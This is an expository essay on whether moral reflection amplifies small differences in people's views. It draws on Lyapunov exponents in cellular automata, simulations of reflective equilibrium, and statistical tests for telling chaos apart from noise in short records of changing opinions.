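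A small web has hardly any exponential growth to measure. With 20 judgments and K = 3, the smallest difference is 1 judgment and the long-run level is between 7 and 8. A difference that grew by half at each step would reach that level in five steps.

### Routes of influence and actual differences

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, that all update by the same rule based only on nearby cells. In the simplest kind, each cell's next value depends on its own current value and those of the cells on either side. For example, each household on a long street might decide every year whether eating meat is wrong, based on its own view and those of its next-door neighbours in the previous year. If households follow the majority of the three, a lone dissenter on an otherwise unanimous street gives in after one year.

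Under any rule of this kind, a change in one household can affect at most 2t + 1 households after t years, so the difference between two streets cannot keep growing exponentially. In *Damage spreading and Lyapunov exponents in cellular automata*, Bagnoli, Rechtman and Ruffo (1992) get an exponential rate by counting copies of the system. Whenever a change spreads to several cells, they assign each changed cell to its own copy, so that changes cannot meet and cancel out. The number of copies equals the number of routes the original change could have taken, and their exponent is the rate at which this number grows.

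Rule 150 shows how different the two counts can be. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbors include an odd number of 1s, so changing one cell always changes the next state of that cell and both its neighbors.

| Step | Routes of influence | Cells that actually differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 27 | 5 |
| 4 | 81 | 3 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 3 |

The number of routes triples at each step, so the exponent is ln 3. But two changes that reach the same cell cancel, and on a long enough row only three cells differ when the number of steps is a power of 2, such as 8 or 16.

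Rollier and Baetens (2026), in *Exact Lyapunov spectra of affine cellular automata and the parity rule*, explain that on a finite row the actual difference has a long-run growth rate of zero under every rule, and only the count of routes can grow exponentially. They defend the count on the grounds that the stability theory of Boolean networks is based on it. When few cells differ and the wiring is random, routes rarely meet, so for a while the number of routes roughly equals the number of differing cells. On a row, however, routes can meet as early as the second step.

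Rollier and Baetens also compared the exponent with the actual damage from flipping one cell, for all 88 essentially different rules of the simplest kind and for two families of rules on a grid. The rank correlations were 0.61, 0.52 and 0.82. At a given exponent, the damage ranged from no cells to nearly half of those the change could have reached.

For moral views, the count of routes would be the number of chains of reasons leading from a doubt about one judgment to other judgments. A person whose judgments are highly connected could have an enormous number of such chains and still change her mind about very little, because some considerations offset others. A positive exponent of this kind is therefore weak evidence that people's views will move apart.

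### Convictions in order of importance

Changing the distance can also produce exponential growth. *Predictability*, a review of ways to measure complexity, points out that damage spreading at a constant speed along a row corresponds to exponential growth under a suitable measure of size. Benatti and colleagues develop this idea for infinite lists of yes-or-no answers. As before, two lists are close if they share a long run of entries from the beginning. With this distance, the lists form a Cantor set, which is compact, has no isolated states, and contains no continuous path between two different states.

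The distance between two lists is multiplied by a constant β, between 0 and 1, for each further entry they share. The exponent would therefore normally depend on β, as it did for the shift. Benatti and colleagues remove this dependence by taking logarithms to the base 1/β. The exponent then measures how many places the first difference between the lists moves towards the front per step.

In a test on rows of 1,000 cells, three cells in the middle were altered and the resulting differences were tracked. The exponent was 1 for rules 30, 90 and 167. It was 0 for rule 73, where the differences stayed in a small region. Under rule 90, the number of differing cells divided by the number of steps tended to zero, even though the exponent was 1. This is possible because the exponent measures how far the differences spread, however few cells differ.

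A list of moral judgments could have a meaningful order if it ran from the convictions most central to a person's outlook to the most peripheral. The exponent would then describe how quickly a disagreement spreads from peripheral judgments to central ones. This seems a reasonable definition of sensitivity in ethics, and it avoids giving judgments about torture and tipping the same weight.

But the exponent depends on how the judgments are ranked. Suppose we have two endless series of judgments, A and B. At every step, each judgment in A copies the current verdict of the next one in A, while those in B never change. If the list alternates between them, as A₁, B₁, A₂, B₂ and so on, a difference in A moves two places per step and the exponent is 2. If two judgments from B follow each one from A, the exponent is 3. Benatti and colleagues prove that renumbering leaves the neighbourhoods intact,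 so the two rankings agree on whether the process is sensitive, even though they give different speeds.

They also warn that the exponent may well diverge in systems with long-range connections, including random Boolean networks. If a central conviction can depend directly on a very peripheral one, a difference a million places down the list can reach the front in one step. The same network of judgments could then have an exponent of 0.41 by Luque and Solé's formula and an infinite one by this definition.

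The list must also be infinite, because the definition uses first differences that are further and further down it. If someone has fifty convictions and a disagreement moves up one place at each step, it reaches the top within fifty steps.

### Counting changed opinions directly

Benatti and colleagues mention the alternative of treating a system of yes-or-no items as intrinsically discrete and studying damage over a limited time. This is probably better for moral views. We can change one judgment, let reflection proceed, and count how many judgments differ after each step from those reached without the change. The counts give a growth factor for those steps without an infinite limit, though this factor is not a Lyapunov exponent in the original sense.

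Physicists who simulate the spread of opinions already do something similar. *Computer Simulations of Opinions* describes copying a population, changing one agent's opinion in the copy, and letting both populations evolve. The damage is the number of agents whose opinions differ between the two populations, regardless of the size of each difference. Counting these agents requires matching each agent with its copy, but it doesn't require a way to measure the distance between opinions.

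In a model with randomness, it matters whether the two populations experience the same chance events. Khaleque and Sen (2013), in *Damage spreading transition in an opinion dynamics model*, tested both cases in a model where a proportion q of the interactions between agents are negative. In the first case, the populations differed in one agent's initial opinion and then experienced the same chance events. Damage spread only when q was above about 0.18. In the second, the populations started with the same opinions but evolved independently, and they came to differ whenever q was above 0. So if 10% of interactions are negative, noise drives two identical populations apart, even though the effect of a single changed opinion would die out under shared chance events. Anyone who saw only the independent runs might mistake that drift for sensitivity to initial opinions.

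The count of changed judgments still depends on which judgments are on the list. If a questionnaire has five questions about euthanasia and one about lying, a person who changes her mind about euthanasia may change five answers, while one who decides that lying is always wrong changes one. A growth factor above 1 could therefore come from a doubt spreading from a topic with few questions to a topic with many. Researchers could check for this by repeating the count with a different set of questions on the same topics.

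## Do formal models of moral reflection amplify small differences?

Random networks of judgments leave out the search for coherence, which is most of what people do when they reflect. Philosophers have recently built models that include this search. In the most thoroughly studied one, two people's views usually end up slightly closer than they began. But the same person can reach different conclusions from the same starting point, because the model makes some choices at random.

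### Scoring a set of views

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) turns reflective equilibrium into a procedure that a computer can follow. A topic is a finite pool of sentences and their negations, with a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and she may have no view on some sentences. She never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may still be inconsistent given the arguments. She also has a theory, a consistent set of sentences from the same pool that serve as her principles.

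Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good her position is:

- Account is high when her commitments match what her theory implies.
- Systematicity is high when a few principles imply many sentences.
- Faithfulness is high when she has kept the commitments she started with. Adding new ones costs nothing.

The achievement function is a weighted average of the three, with weights that add up to 1:

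Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness.

Each measure has the form 1 − x², so small shortfalls lower the score very little. For faithfulness, x is the number of original commitments she has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences in the pool (not counting negations). For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves. For account, x is a total of penalties divided by the number of sentences in the pool. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to the total, and each implied sentence on which she has no view adds 0.3.

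The person first picks the theory that gives the highest score with her current commitments, then picks the commitments that give the highest score with that theory. She repeats both steps until neither changes anything. If several options tie for best, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always stops, because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many positions. The model therefore cannot be chaotic. A difference between two people can still grow or shrink by the time they stop.

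Her original commitments remain part of her state, because faithfulness is always measured against them. Two people who now hold the same commitments and theory may still diverge if their original commitments differed.

### A trolley example

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences about killing one person to save five:

1. A judge must not frame an innocent person, who would be executed, to save five hostages from rioters.
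2. A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five.
4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone.

Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and the negation of sentence 2. Someone starts by accepting 1, 2 and 3, with weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. She ends with sentence 4 as her only principle. She still accepts 1 and 3 but now rejects 2, reversing her judgment about diverting the trolley.

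The formulas show why this position beats two alternatives that keep all her original judgments.

| Theory | Commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, not 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 |
| 4 | 1, not 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

When sentence 4 is her theory, reversing one judgment lowers her score by only 0.006 through the faithfulness term. Bringing her commitments fully into line with the theory raises her score by 0.058 through the account term.

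### Starting points that differ by one sentence

Beisbart and colleagues give two pairs of examples in which the starting points differ by one sentence. The examples use seven sentences, and the first two are rival principles. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. The weights are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10.

In one pair, the first person starts by accepting sentences 3, 4 and 5, and the second also accepts sentence 2. Both adopt sentence 1 as their only principle and end with the same commitments.

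In the other pair, one person accepts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the other accepts 3, 4, 5 and 7 but rejects 6. The person who rejects 6 ends up with sentence 1 as her principle. For the person who accepts 6, the two principles are equally good, and a random choice decides between them. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, she first adopts 2 and 3 as principles and accepts everything they imply. She then drops 3 from her theory because the theory scores better without it, and finally drops 3 from her commitments too.

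These two people began by disagreeing about one sentence. They end by contradicting each other on four, and on two more only one of them has a view. This isn't clear evidence of amplification, because two people who both started by accepting all five sentences could end up just as far apart if their random choices differed. The judgment about sentence 6 matters because it breaks a tie, so the example shows sensitivity at one unusual starting point, not at starting points in general.

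### Do two people end up closer together?

Freivogel ran the model on a much larger scale. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points, 26,000 in all. He used the weights from the trolley example, which he had chosen because they often lead to full equilibria. In a full equilibrium, the theory implies exactly the person's commitments, and no other position has a higher score. When options tied, he followed all of them.

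Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium: 10,440 led to exactly one, and the other 3,181 (23%) led to several. In 2,444 pairs, each person could reach only one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) it was the same one for both people.

To see whether the others had come closer, Freivogel measured the distance between two people's commitments. A sentence counts 2 if the two people contradict each other on it, 1 if only one of them has a view, and 0 otherwise. He divided the total by 14, the largest value possible with seven sentences. The average distance was 0.54 between starting points and 0.43 between endpoints. The share of pairs whose commitments could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% to 31%.

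Among pairs whose commitments were compatible at the start, 17% ended up incompatible after reflection. Freivogel explains that the only theories covering both people's commitments may be very unsystematic, so each person picks a simpler theory, and the two theories conflict.

He repeated the simulations with other weights.

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Average distance at start | Average distance at end | Pairs with one endpoint each that agree |
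|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 34% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 27% |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 31% |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 24% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 15% |

The average distance fell in every case, but hardly at all in the last two rows, where faithfulness has more weight. Freivogel attributes the increased agreement mainly to systematicity, because it limits people to the small number of theories that imply many claims from few principles.

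### Why the change in distance is not a Lyapunov exponent

Freivogel's comparison is the closest thing in these models to a measurement of expansion or contraction, because it applies the same distance measure to the same pairs before and after reflection. With his main weights, the average distance after reflection is about 0.8 times the average before. The logarithm of 0.8 is negative, but it is not a Lyapunov exponent.

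An exponent describes very small separations, but these pairs start more than half the maximum distance apart on average, so they may not show how close pairs behave. For example, the average distance between two random points on a circle is a quarter of the circle, and it stays the same after any number of steps of the doubling map. Random pairs therefore show no average growth, although the map's exponent is ln 2. Freivogel found that the median pair became slightly more similar at most levels of initial similarity, but the improvement was somewhat smaller for pairs that started out similar.

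Everyone in the model also stops eventually. If two people stop at different places, the distance between them stays fixed, so its average growth rate per step approaches zero as the number of steps increases, whether they moved apart or closer together before stopping.

Finally, part of the divergence is noise from random choices built into the models. When one starting point leads to several equilibria, two people who start out identical can end up apart, even though there was no difference to amplify. This happens often. In his dissertation, *Virtuously Circular*, Freivogel (2023) ran 276,000 combinations of arguments, starting commitments and weights, and random choices made them branch into 674,297 endpoints. A researcher could remove this noise by giving both people the same fixed rule for breaking ties, much as physicists expose two simulated populations to the same chance events.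 Any remaining growth in the gap between them would then come from the difference in their starting points.

### Close neighbours

Another set of Freivogel's simulations includes close starting points, because he ran the model from every possible starting point for each of 30 sets of arguments. A person can accept, reject or have no view on each of the seven sentences, which gives 3⁷ − 1, or 2,186, starting points, excluding the one with no commitments. Across the 30 sets, the median number of starting points that reached a full equilibrium was 870, and the median number of different endpoints was only 22. The endpoints still covered a wide range of opinion. For every set of arguments, each sentence appeared in some endpoint and its negation in another.

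Small changes can matter even with so few endpoints. In the set of arguments that Freivogel describes in detail, half of the endpoints could be reached from 23 starting points or fewer. Each starting point has 14 neighbours, because a person can change her attitude to any of the seven sentences in two ways. If 27 starting points that lead to the same endpoint are packed as tightly as possible, they agree on four sentences and include every combination of attitudes to the other three. Each then has 6 neighbours inside the group and 8 outside it. So for at least half of the endpoints, most one-sentence changes put the endpoint out of reach.

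This isn't yet evidence of amplification, because the changed starting point may lead to another endpoint very near the original one, and Freivogel does not report how far apart neighbouring starting points end up. One sentence out of seven is also a large part of a person's views on the topic. His simulations show that reflection brings people with very different views slightly closer on average, but they don't show what it does to people who already agree about nearly everything.

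Small differences in the weights can matter too. Freivogel's dissertation shows that the weights for which a given set of positions scores highest form a convex region. A slight change in how much someone values simplicity has no effect on which positions are best unless their weights are close to the border of a region, where it can change the best positions completely. The weights stay fixed during reflection, so the difference between two people's weights never grows. Most people would not be near a border unless the regions were very small.

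Nobody knows how far this extends to larger sets of views. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of the model and found that its behaviour depended crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. They declined to say which version performs best in general. Freivogel mentions a philosophical application of reflective equilibrium with more than a hundred elements and expects many more ties in such cases.

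### Judging one case at a time

In the model so far, a person compares every possible theory at once. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) instead models people who come across cases one by one. A case is a list of five yes-or-no features. A person's principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which sets how similar other cases must be to the central one for the principle to cover them. For some cases, the person also has an intuition that she should accept or reject them.

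When an intuition conflicts with her principle, she can change the central case, change the tolerance, set the intuition aside, or postpone the decision. She never reverses an earlier verdict, and when a postponed case comes up again, she drops her intuition about it. These rules guarantee that everyone reaches an equilibrium.

An example with four features shows how two people who start with the same principle can come to disagree. Suppose their principle is centred on YYYN and covers cases that differ from it in at most one feature. Both have an intuition that they should accept NYYY, which differs in two. Each can include it by moving the centre to either NYYN or YYYY. These new principles cover five cases each but have only two in common, so if the two people choose differently, they disagree about 6 of the 16 possible cases. Their next verdicts will also differ, and since they cannot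 take these back, the verdicts limit how each of them can change her principle later.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people who did not communicate. There were 128 possible equilibria, not counting principles that cover everything or nothing. When people started with different principles, the group ended with close to ten different equilibria on average. When they all started with the same principle, they reached fewer different equilibria but still diverged, and they diverged more when they had intuitions about more cases.

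Groups reliably ended with few equilibria only if their members started with the same principle, considered the cases in the same order, had intuitions about the same proportion of cases, resolved conflicts in similar ways, and agreed on which features were more important. A little randomness in how members resolved conflicts was enough to lead them to different principles, and the effect was larger when they saw the cases in different orders. These principles were usually not close to each other. Making the intuitions more systematic by tying them all to one key feature helped only when few cases came with intuitions.

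This is compatible with Freivogel's finding that people move closer together. If people start with the same principle, the distance between their principles is zero, so any change has to be an increase. The two studies also measure convergence differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter count how many equilibria are exactly the same, and by that standard most of Freivogel's pairs also fail to converge.

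Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that choices accumulate and have effects later on. This could be because each new choice adds a difference of its own, as repeated coin tosses would, or because an early difference grows by affecting later choices. Changing one early choice while keeping the other random choices the same would distinguish between these explanations, but the number of equilibria in a group does not.

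### The dispute over convergence

Philosophers debated whether reflective equilibrium converges long before anyone simulated it. According to Freivogel, Bonevac (2004) and McPherson (2015) argue that the process is path dependent, because the result can depend on the order of adjustments and because the method often permits several adjustments without determining which to make. For example, someone might believe that pigs suffer as much as dogs, that if they do then it is wrong to farm them, and that it is not wrong to farm them. Giving up any one of these beliefs makes the other two consistent, and consistency alone gives her no reason to pick a particular one. Her choice then affects what she will find coherent later.

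The model of Beisbart and colleagues is only a partial answer to this argument. Because a person in the model revises her whole theory or all her commitments at once, the order of individual revisions cannot matter, and ties are the only source of path dependence. Real people cannot compare thousands of positions at once. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers usually describe reflection as piecemeal, and they suggest a version in which a person changes at most one commitment at a time. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents revise piecemeal, and the order of their revisions matters a good deal. The path-dependence argument therefore seems strong as a claim about human reflection.

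Kelly and McGrath (2010) raise a different problem. They grant, for the sake of argument, that each person reaches a single equilibrium, but argue that people with different starting points may reach very different equilibria even if they all follow the method perfectly. Critics often blame the method's conservatism, since people who use it adjust their existing views and may never remove their deepest disagreements. Kelly and McGrath suggest that a good method should lead careful inquirers to converge, and conclude that being in reflective equilibrium is not enough to justify a view.

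If the charge of conservatism is correct, it counts against sensitive dependence. Two perfectly conservative people would never change their minds, so they would stay exactly as far apart as they started. Freivogel's results give the charge some support, since distances hardly fell when faithfulness had a large weight. He replies that critics have neglected systematicity, which pulls people towards a limited number of theories. He also accepts that several equilibria may be equally justified, so he does not regard the lack of a unique answer as a failure. Baumgaertner and Lassiter agree with Kelly and McGrath that convergence is not guaranteed, but they think different starting points only partly explain this, because their agents also diverge from shared starting points.

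Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe a further reply from Tersman, who argues that when two people equally well placed to judge disagree about a judgment, neither should use it as a starting point. This removes some of the differences people begin with, but Tersman admits that it also leaves fewer judgments for choosing between theories, which makes ties more likely.

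The other reply comes from a follow-up study in which Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents tell one another how they classified each case. According to Brun and colleagues, groups that communicated more were more likely to agree on a principle. Each agent's verdict serves as a precedent for the others, especially when an agent's intuition conflicts with its principle. But a group that agrees because its members follow early verdicts might have agreed on a different principle if another agent had spoken first.

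## Can a record of someone's changing views tell chaos from noise?

Researchers can run a simulated reflector thousands of times, from any starting point. For an actual person or society they usually have a single history, such as a diary, a set of essays or a series of survey results. If the views in it change irregularly, the cause may be a deterministic rule that magnifies small differences, or it may be chance events. Scientists have long tried to separate these explanations in single records of epidemics, brain waves and share prices. Their tests work well for some narrower questions, but most need far more data than a record of moral views contains. They also face an objection of principle that would remain however long the record was.

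### A rule and a coin with the same record

Suppose a number follows the doubling map, and an observer writes "heads" whenever it is below ½ and "tails" otherwise. Nolland (2025) points out in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* that if the starting number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the record has exactly the same probabilities as a series of fair coin tosses. This is because the heads and tails are the number's binary digits, which are independent of one another when the number is chosen at random. No test on the record can therefore tell the map from the coin, even with a billion entries.

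Measuring the number more precisely would not rule out a random source. Suppose a better instrument shows the first ten binary digits, so that the observer can tell which of 1,024 small intervals the number is in. At each step the first digit drops out, the other nine move up one place, and a new tenth digit appears, so only two intervals can follow any given one. A series of independent random choices would soon break this pattern. But a device that holds ten digits, and at each step deletes the first, moves the others up and tosses a coin to fill the last place, would produce records with the same probabilities as those of the map. If the instrument showed twenty digits, a device with twenty digits would match that too.

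Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, calls a deterministic system and a random process observationally equivalent if they have the same possible observations with the same probabilities. Building on work by the mathematician Donald Ornstein, she proves that for many chaotic systems that scientists use, including Lorenz's weather model observed at regular intervals, some Markov process gives the same predictions at any chosen level of precision, though each level may need a different process. In a Markov process, the probabilities for the next outcome depend only on the present one.

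Conversely, for any random process, we can construct a deterministic system that produces the same observations. We define the system's state as the whole sequence of the process's past and future outcomes, and let the rule move along the sequence one place at a time. Werndl calls this a cheat from a philosophical point of view. Applied to a religious conversion, it would mean that the convert's state at birth already contained a list of all her later opinions, which is a poor explanation. The device with ten digits is a more serious rival, because it is simple and resembles models that scientists use.

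A deterministic rule can also produce a random-looking record without being chaotic. Werndl's example is rotation round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step, which never changes the gap between two points. Yet if an observer can distinguish only finitely many regions of the circle, at least one region has two or more possible successors, each with a probability between 0 and 1.

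### Evidence from outside the record

The philosopher John Winnie replied to an earlier version of this argument that the deterministic description is preferable, because a finer instrument could always rule out any particular random process. Werndl accepts this reasoning only if observations can become finer without limit. In *Determinism and Indeterminism*, a later survey, she considers how to choose between the descriptions with the instruments we have. She describes nine days of London temperatures, sorted into eight ranges, that fit both a deterministic rule and a Markov process. If the deterministic rule followed from a well-confirmed theory of fluids and the Markov process did not, the theory's successes elsewhere would support the rule. In the same way, observations of planets supported Galileo's account of falling bodies once Newton's theory connected the two.

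This is a good reply for systems whose mechanism physicists understand. Someone who knows that a machine doubles a number, and has seen similar machines do so, has a reason independent of the sequence of heads and tails to prefer the map to the coin. Nobody has a comparable theory of moral reflection from which to derive how a person's views will change. The argument could also favour noise. If neuroscientists established that close decisions often depend on random events in single nerve cells, that would indirectly support a random model of moral change.

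Nolland draws the more radical conclusion that where deterministic and random descriptions fit equally well, we should commit ourselves mainly to what they share, the set of possible histories and their probabilities. For moral change, this would mean reporting how often people in one position move to another, without taking a view on whether a hidden starting difference or a chance event moved any particular person. That is a sensible policy for a historian, but the difference between the descriptions matters for forecasting a person's idealized values. If her reflection is deterministic, more precise knowledge of her present state would extend the forecast, though perhaps only slightly, whereas it would not if chance events during reflection decide the outcome.

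In practice, researchers choose a particular kind of noise and check whether it could plausibly have produced the record, rather than trying to exclude every possible random process.

### Forecasts that get worse with distance

Sugihara and May (1990), in *Nonlinear forecasting as a way of distinguishing chaos from measurement error*, used the fact that chaotic systems are predictable for a short time. They took the last few values before a given point in a record, found the earlier stretches that most resembled them, and predicted that whatever followed those stretches would follow again. They did this at many points and for several distances into the future, then computed the correlation between predictions and outcomes at each distance.

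With the doubling map, suppose the closest earlier value differs from the present one by 0.001. The forecast error is 0.002 after one step, 0.016 after four and 0.256 after eight, so the forecasts are excellent at first but soon become useless. If the record were a series of independent random values, forecasts would be equally bad for any number of steps ahead, and if it were a regular cycle with random measurement errors, they would be about equally good. A decline in accuracy therefore rules out both alternatives.

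Forecasts that get worse the further ahead they reach do not rule out noise. Tsonis and Elsner (1992) noted in *Nonlinear prediction as a way of distinguishing chaos from random fractal sequences* that forecasts of autocorrelated noise, which carries over from one moment to the next, can also become less accurate with distance. Suppose someone's concern for animals fluctuates around a fixed average, and each month's deviation is 0.9 times the previous month's plus a random disturbance. The best possible forecast correlates with the outcome at 0.9 one month ahead, 0.59 five months ahead and 0.35 ten months ahead. This resembles the decline that chaos produces, but the rule is not chaotic, because if two people followed it and met the same disturbances, the gap between them would shrink by a tenth every month.

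Tsonis and Elsner proposed examining how the error grows, not just whether it grows. In a chaotic system, a small error grows by a roughly constant factor at each step, while in a random walk the typical error grows with the square root of the number of steps. To see the difference, forecast errors must start very small, which requires a record long enough to contain very close matches.

The forecaster also needs a measure of how similar two stretches of the record are. If the record contains only labels, she can look for exact matches, such as earlier occasions when someone went from Kantian to utilitarian and back, and count how often the predicted label was correct. But a predicted label is either right or wrong, so she has no small error whose growth she could follow.

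### Scrambled copies of the record

A different approach, which Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, named the method of surrogate data, has four steps:

1. Choose a null hypothesis, a simple random process that might explain the record.
2. Generate many artificial records, or surrogates, that share certain features with the real one and are otherwise random.
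3. Compute a statistic, such as the forecasting error, for the real record and for every surrogate.
4. Subtract the surrogates' average from the real value and divide the difference by the surrogates' standard deviation.

If the surrogates' values are roughly normally distributed, a difference of two standard deviations or more would occur about 5% of the time under the null hypothesis.

The simplest hypothesis is that each entry is independent of the others. To test it, the researcher shuffles the entries to make surrogates, which works even when the entries are categories rather than numbers. Suppose a twenty-year record contains 13 years at position A, 7 at position B, and never two Bs in a row. Of the 77,520 ways to arrange these entries, 3,432 keep all the Bs apart, so a random shuffle would separate them only 4.4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the person's position in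 one year affects her position in the next. But someone who tossed a coin each year at A and always left B after a year would also never have two Bs in a row. Shuffling destroys every connection between successive entries, including those that have nothing to do with chaos, and Marwan (2010), in *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis*, warns against inferring chaos from a shuffling test for this kind of reason.

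For numerical records, Theiler and colleagues use a more demanding hypothesis. Their surrogates have the same Fourier spectrum as the real record (the same mixture of slow and fast fluctuations) and therefore the same autocorrelation. The person whose concern for animals fluctuates with a factor of 0.9 would usually pass this test as ordinary noise. If a record fails, its explanation must involve something nonlinear, such as a response that is not proportional to its cause.

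A nonlinear process need not be chaotic, and Theiler and colleagues describe nonlinearity as considerably easier to detect than chaos. They mention random processes, popular among economists, in which past values help to predict the size of the next change but not its direction. A person's moral views might likewise change a great deal in some periods, such as adolescence or after a bereavement, and very little in others, in a random direction each time. Her record would then fail the test for linear noise even though no small difference had grown into a large one.

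The method also assumes a stationary process, one whose probabilities stay the same over time. This is a poor assumption for a person who grows up, gains experience and becomes set in her ways. Slow, regular swings are also a problem. *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times* (Theiler, Linsay and Rubin, 1992) reports that surrogate and forecasting tests tend to indicate nonlinearity in records that keep a steady rhythm for a long time, even when the process is linear.

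### The order of successive values

Some tests use only whether values rise or fall. Christoph Bandt and Bernd Pompe proposed recording the size order of each run of d successive values. Three different values can occur in six orders, from steadily rising to steadily falling. The permutation entropy is the average information in these patterns, −Σ p ln p, where p is the relative frequency of each pattern. For runs of three values, its maximum is ln 6, or about 1.79, which occurs when all six patterns are equally common, as they are in a long series of independent random numbers.

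Amigó and others observed that many deterministic rules have forbidden patterns, which never occur. The rule in Werndl's London example, which replaces a temperature T between 0 and 30 degrees by 4T(1 − T/30), shows why. Temperatures above 22.5 degrees always fall to below 22.5 the next day, and temperatures between 0 and 22.5 always rise, so the temperature never falls two days in a row. With independent random values, every pattern eventually occurs.

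In a short record, a pattern may be missing by chance. Ten independent random values have a 23% chance of containing no three consecutive values that steadily fall. For twenty values the chance is about 3%, but the chance that at least one of the six possible three-value patterns is missing is higher. Longer patterns are more informative but need much more data, since four values can be ordered in 24 ways and five in 120. Marwan considers patterns of three values the best choice in most cases. Autocorrelation can also cause patterns to be missing, because a slowly drifting quantity rises or falls for long stretches and seldom produces the other patterns.

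These tests use only the rank order of the recorded values, so they need no agreed distances between them. It makes no difference whether we record the weight a person gives to animals or the logarithm of that weight, although the choice can alter whether two people seem to be diverging. Matilla-García and Ruiz Marín (2010), in *A new test for chaos and determinism based on symbolic dynamics*, list this invariance among the advantages of their method. They convert short stretches of a record into symbols according to rank, use permutation entropy to check whether the values are independent, and use a modified version of it to check for determinism. In a comment on their paper, Elsinger (2013) wrote that the results needed some clarifications. Kulp and Zunino (2014), in *Discriminating chaotic and stochastic dynamics through the permutation spectrum test*, report that their test succeeds on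 simulated examples where other techniques fail, including autocorrelated noise, but they describe it as heuristic.

The symbols in these tests record which numbers are larger, though they look like labels for moral positions. Whole moral outlooks have no natural order, so numbering them would create patterns that depended on the numbering. Someone who holds the same position for ten years also produces only ties.

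| Test | What the record must contain | What can look like chaos |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting at increasing distances | Values with a measure of similarity | Autocorrelated noise |
| Shuffled surrogates | Bare categories are enough | Any influence of the past on the present |
| Surrogates with the same spectrum | Numbers from a stationary process | Nonlinear noise, or long steady rhythms |
| Ordinal patterns | Ordered values, mostly without ties | Patterns missing by luck or through slow drift |
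| Estimated Lyapunov exponent | Values with a metric | Chance disturbances |

### How long a record has to be

To estimate a Lyapunov exponent from one record, a researcher looks for two moments when the system was in nearly the same state, then measures how quickly the states that followed diverged. Random disturbances also make these states diverge, and the usual methods cannot distinguish this effect from sensitive dependence. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) describes the resulting estimates as unstable because they often depend heavily on the researcher's choice of settings, noise, and the length of the record.

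Near-returns become rarer as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose N recorded states are spread over a region with D dimensions, and two states count as close if their distance is at most a fraction ρ of the region's width. A state's neighbourhood covers roughly ρᴰ of the region, so it contains about Nρᴰ recorded states.

 Here S is a factor that depends on the shape of the region, and a rough estimate can take it to be 1. To have at least one close neighbour for each state, we then need

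N ≥ (1/ρ)ᴰ, or N ≥ 10ᴰ if "close" means within a tenth of the width.

Estimating the number of dimensions, D, takes less data than estimating Lyapunov exponents, because it requires only some close pairs of points anywhere in the record. A record of N points has about N²/2 pairs, so N can be as small as about 10^(D/2). Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle published this limit and the one for Lyapunov exponents in 1992. *Detecting chaos in a complex system* (2013) states both as Q log₁₀ N ≥ D, where Q is 2 for the dimension and 1 for Lyapunov exponents. The numerical results in *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) were essentially consistent with the limit for dimensions, by which 10,000 points cannot reveal a dimension above 8.

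| Dimensions (D) | Minimum entries to estimate D | Minimum entries for an exponent | Time to collect the latter at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 days |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 3 months |
| 3 | 32 | 1,000 | 2.7 years |
| 5 | 316 | 100,000 | 274 years |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 27 million years |

The true requirements are probably higher. Marwan thinks a tenth of the width is too loose a standard of closeness, and cites an estimate that Lyapunov exponents require between 10ᴰ and 30ᴰ entries. *The prediction of future from the past* (2012) reports a proposal that reliable estimates of dimension require 42ᴰ.

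Most people probably make only a handful of major moral revisions in a lifetime. With six revisions, the rule for exponents allows at most 0.8 dimensions, and even the doubling map needs one, because its states fill an interval. An exponent computed from someone's six changes of mind would therefore be worthless as evidence of chaos or stability, whatever its sign.

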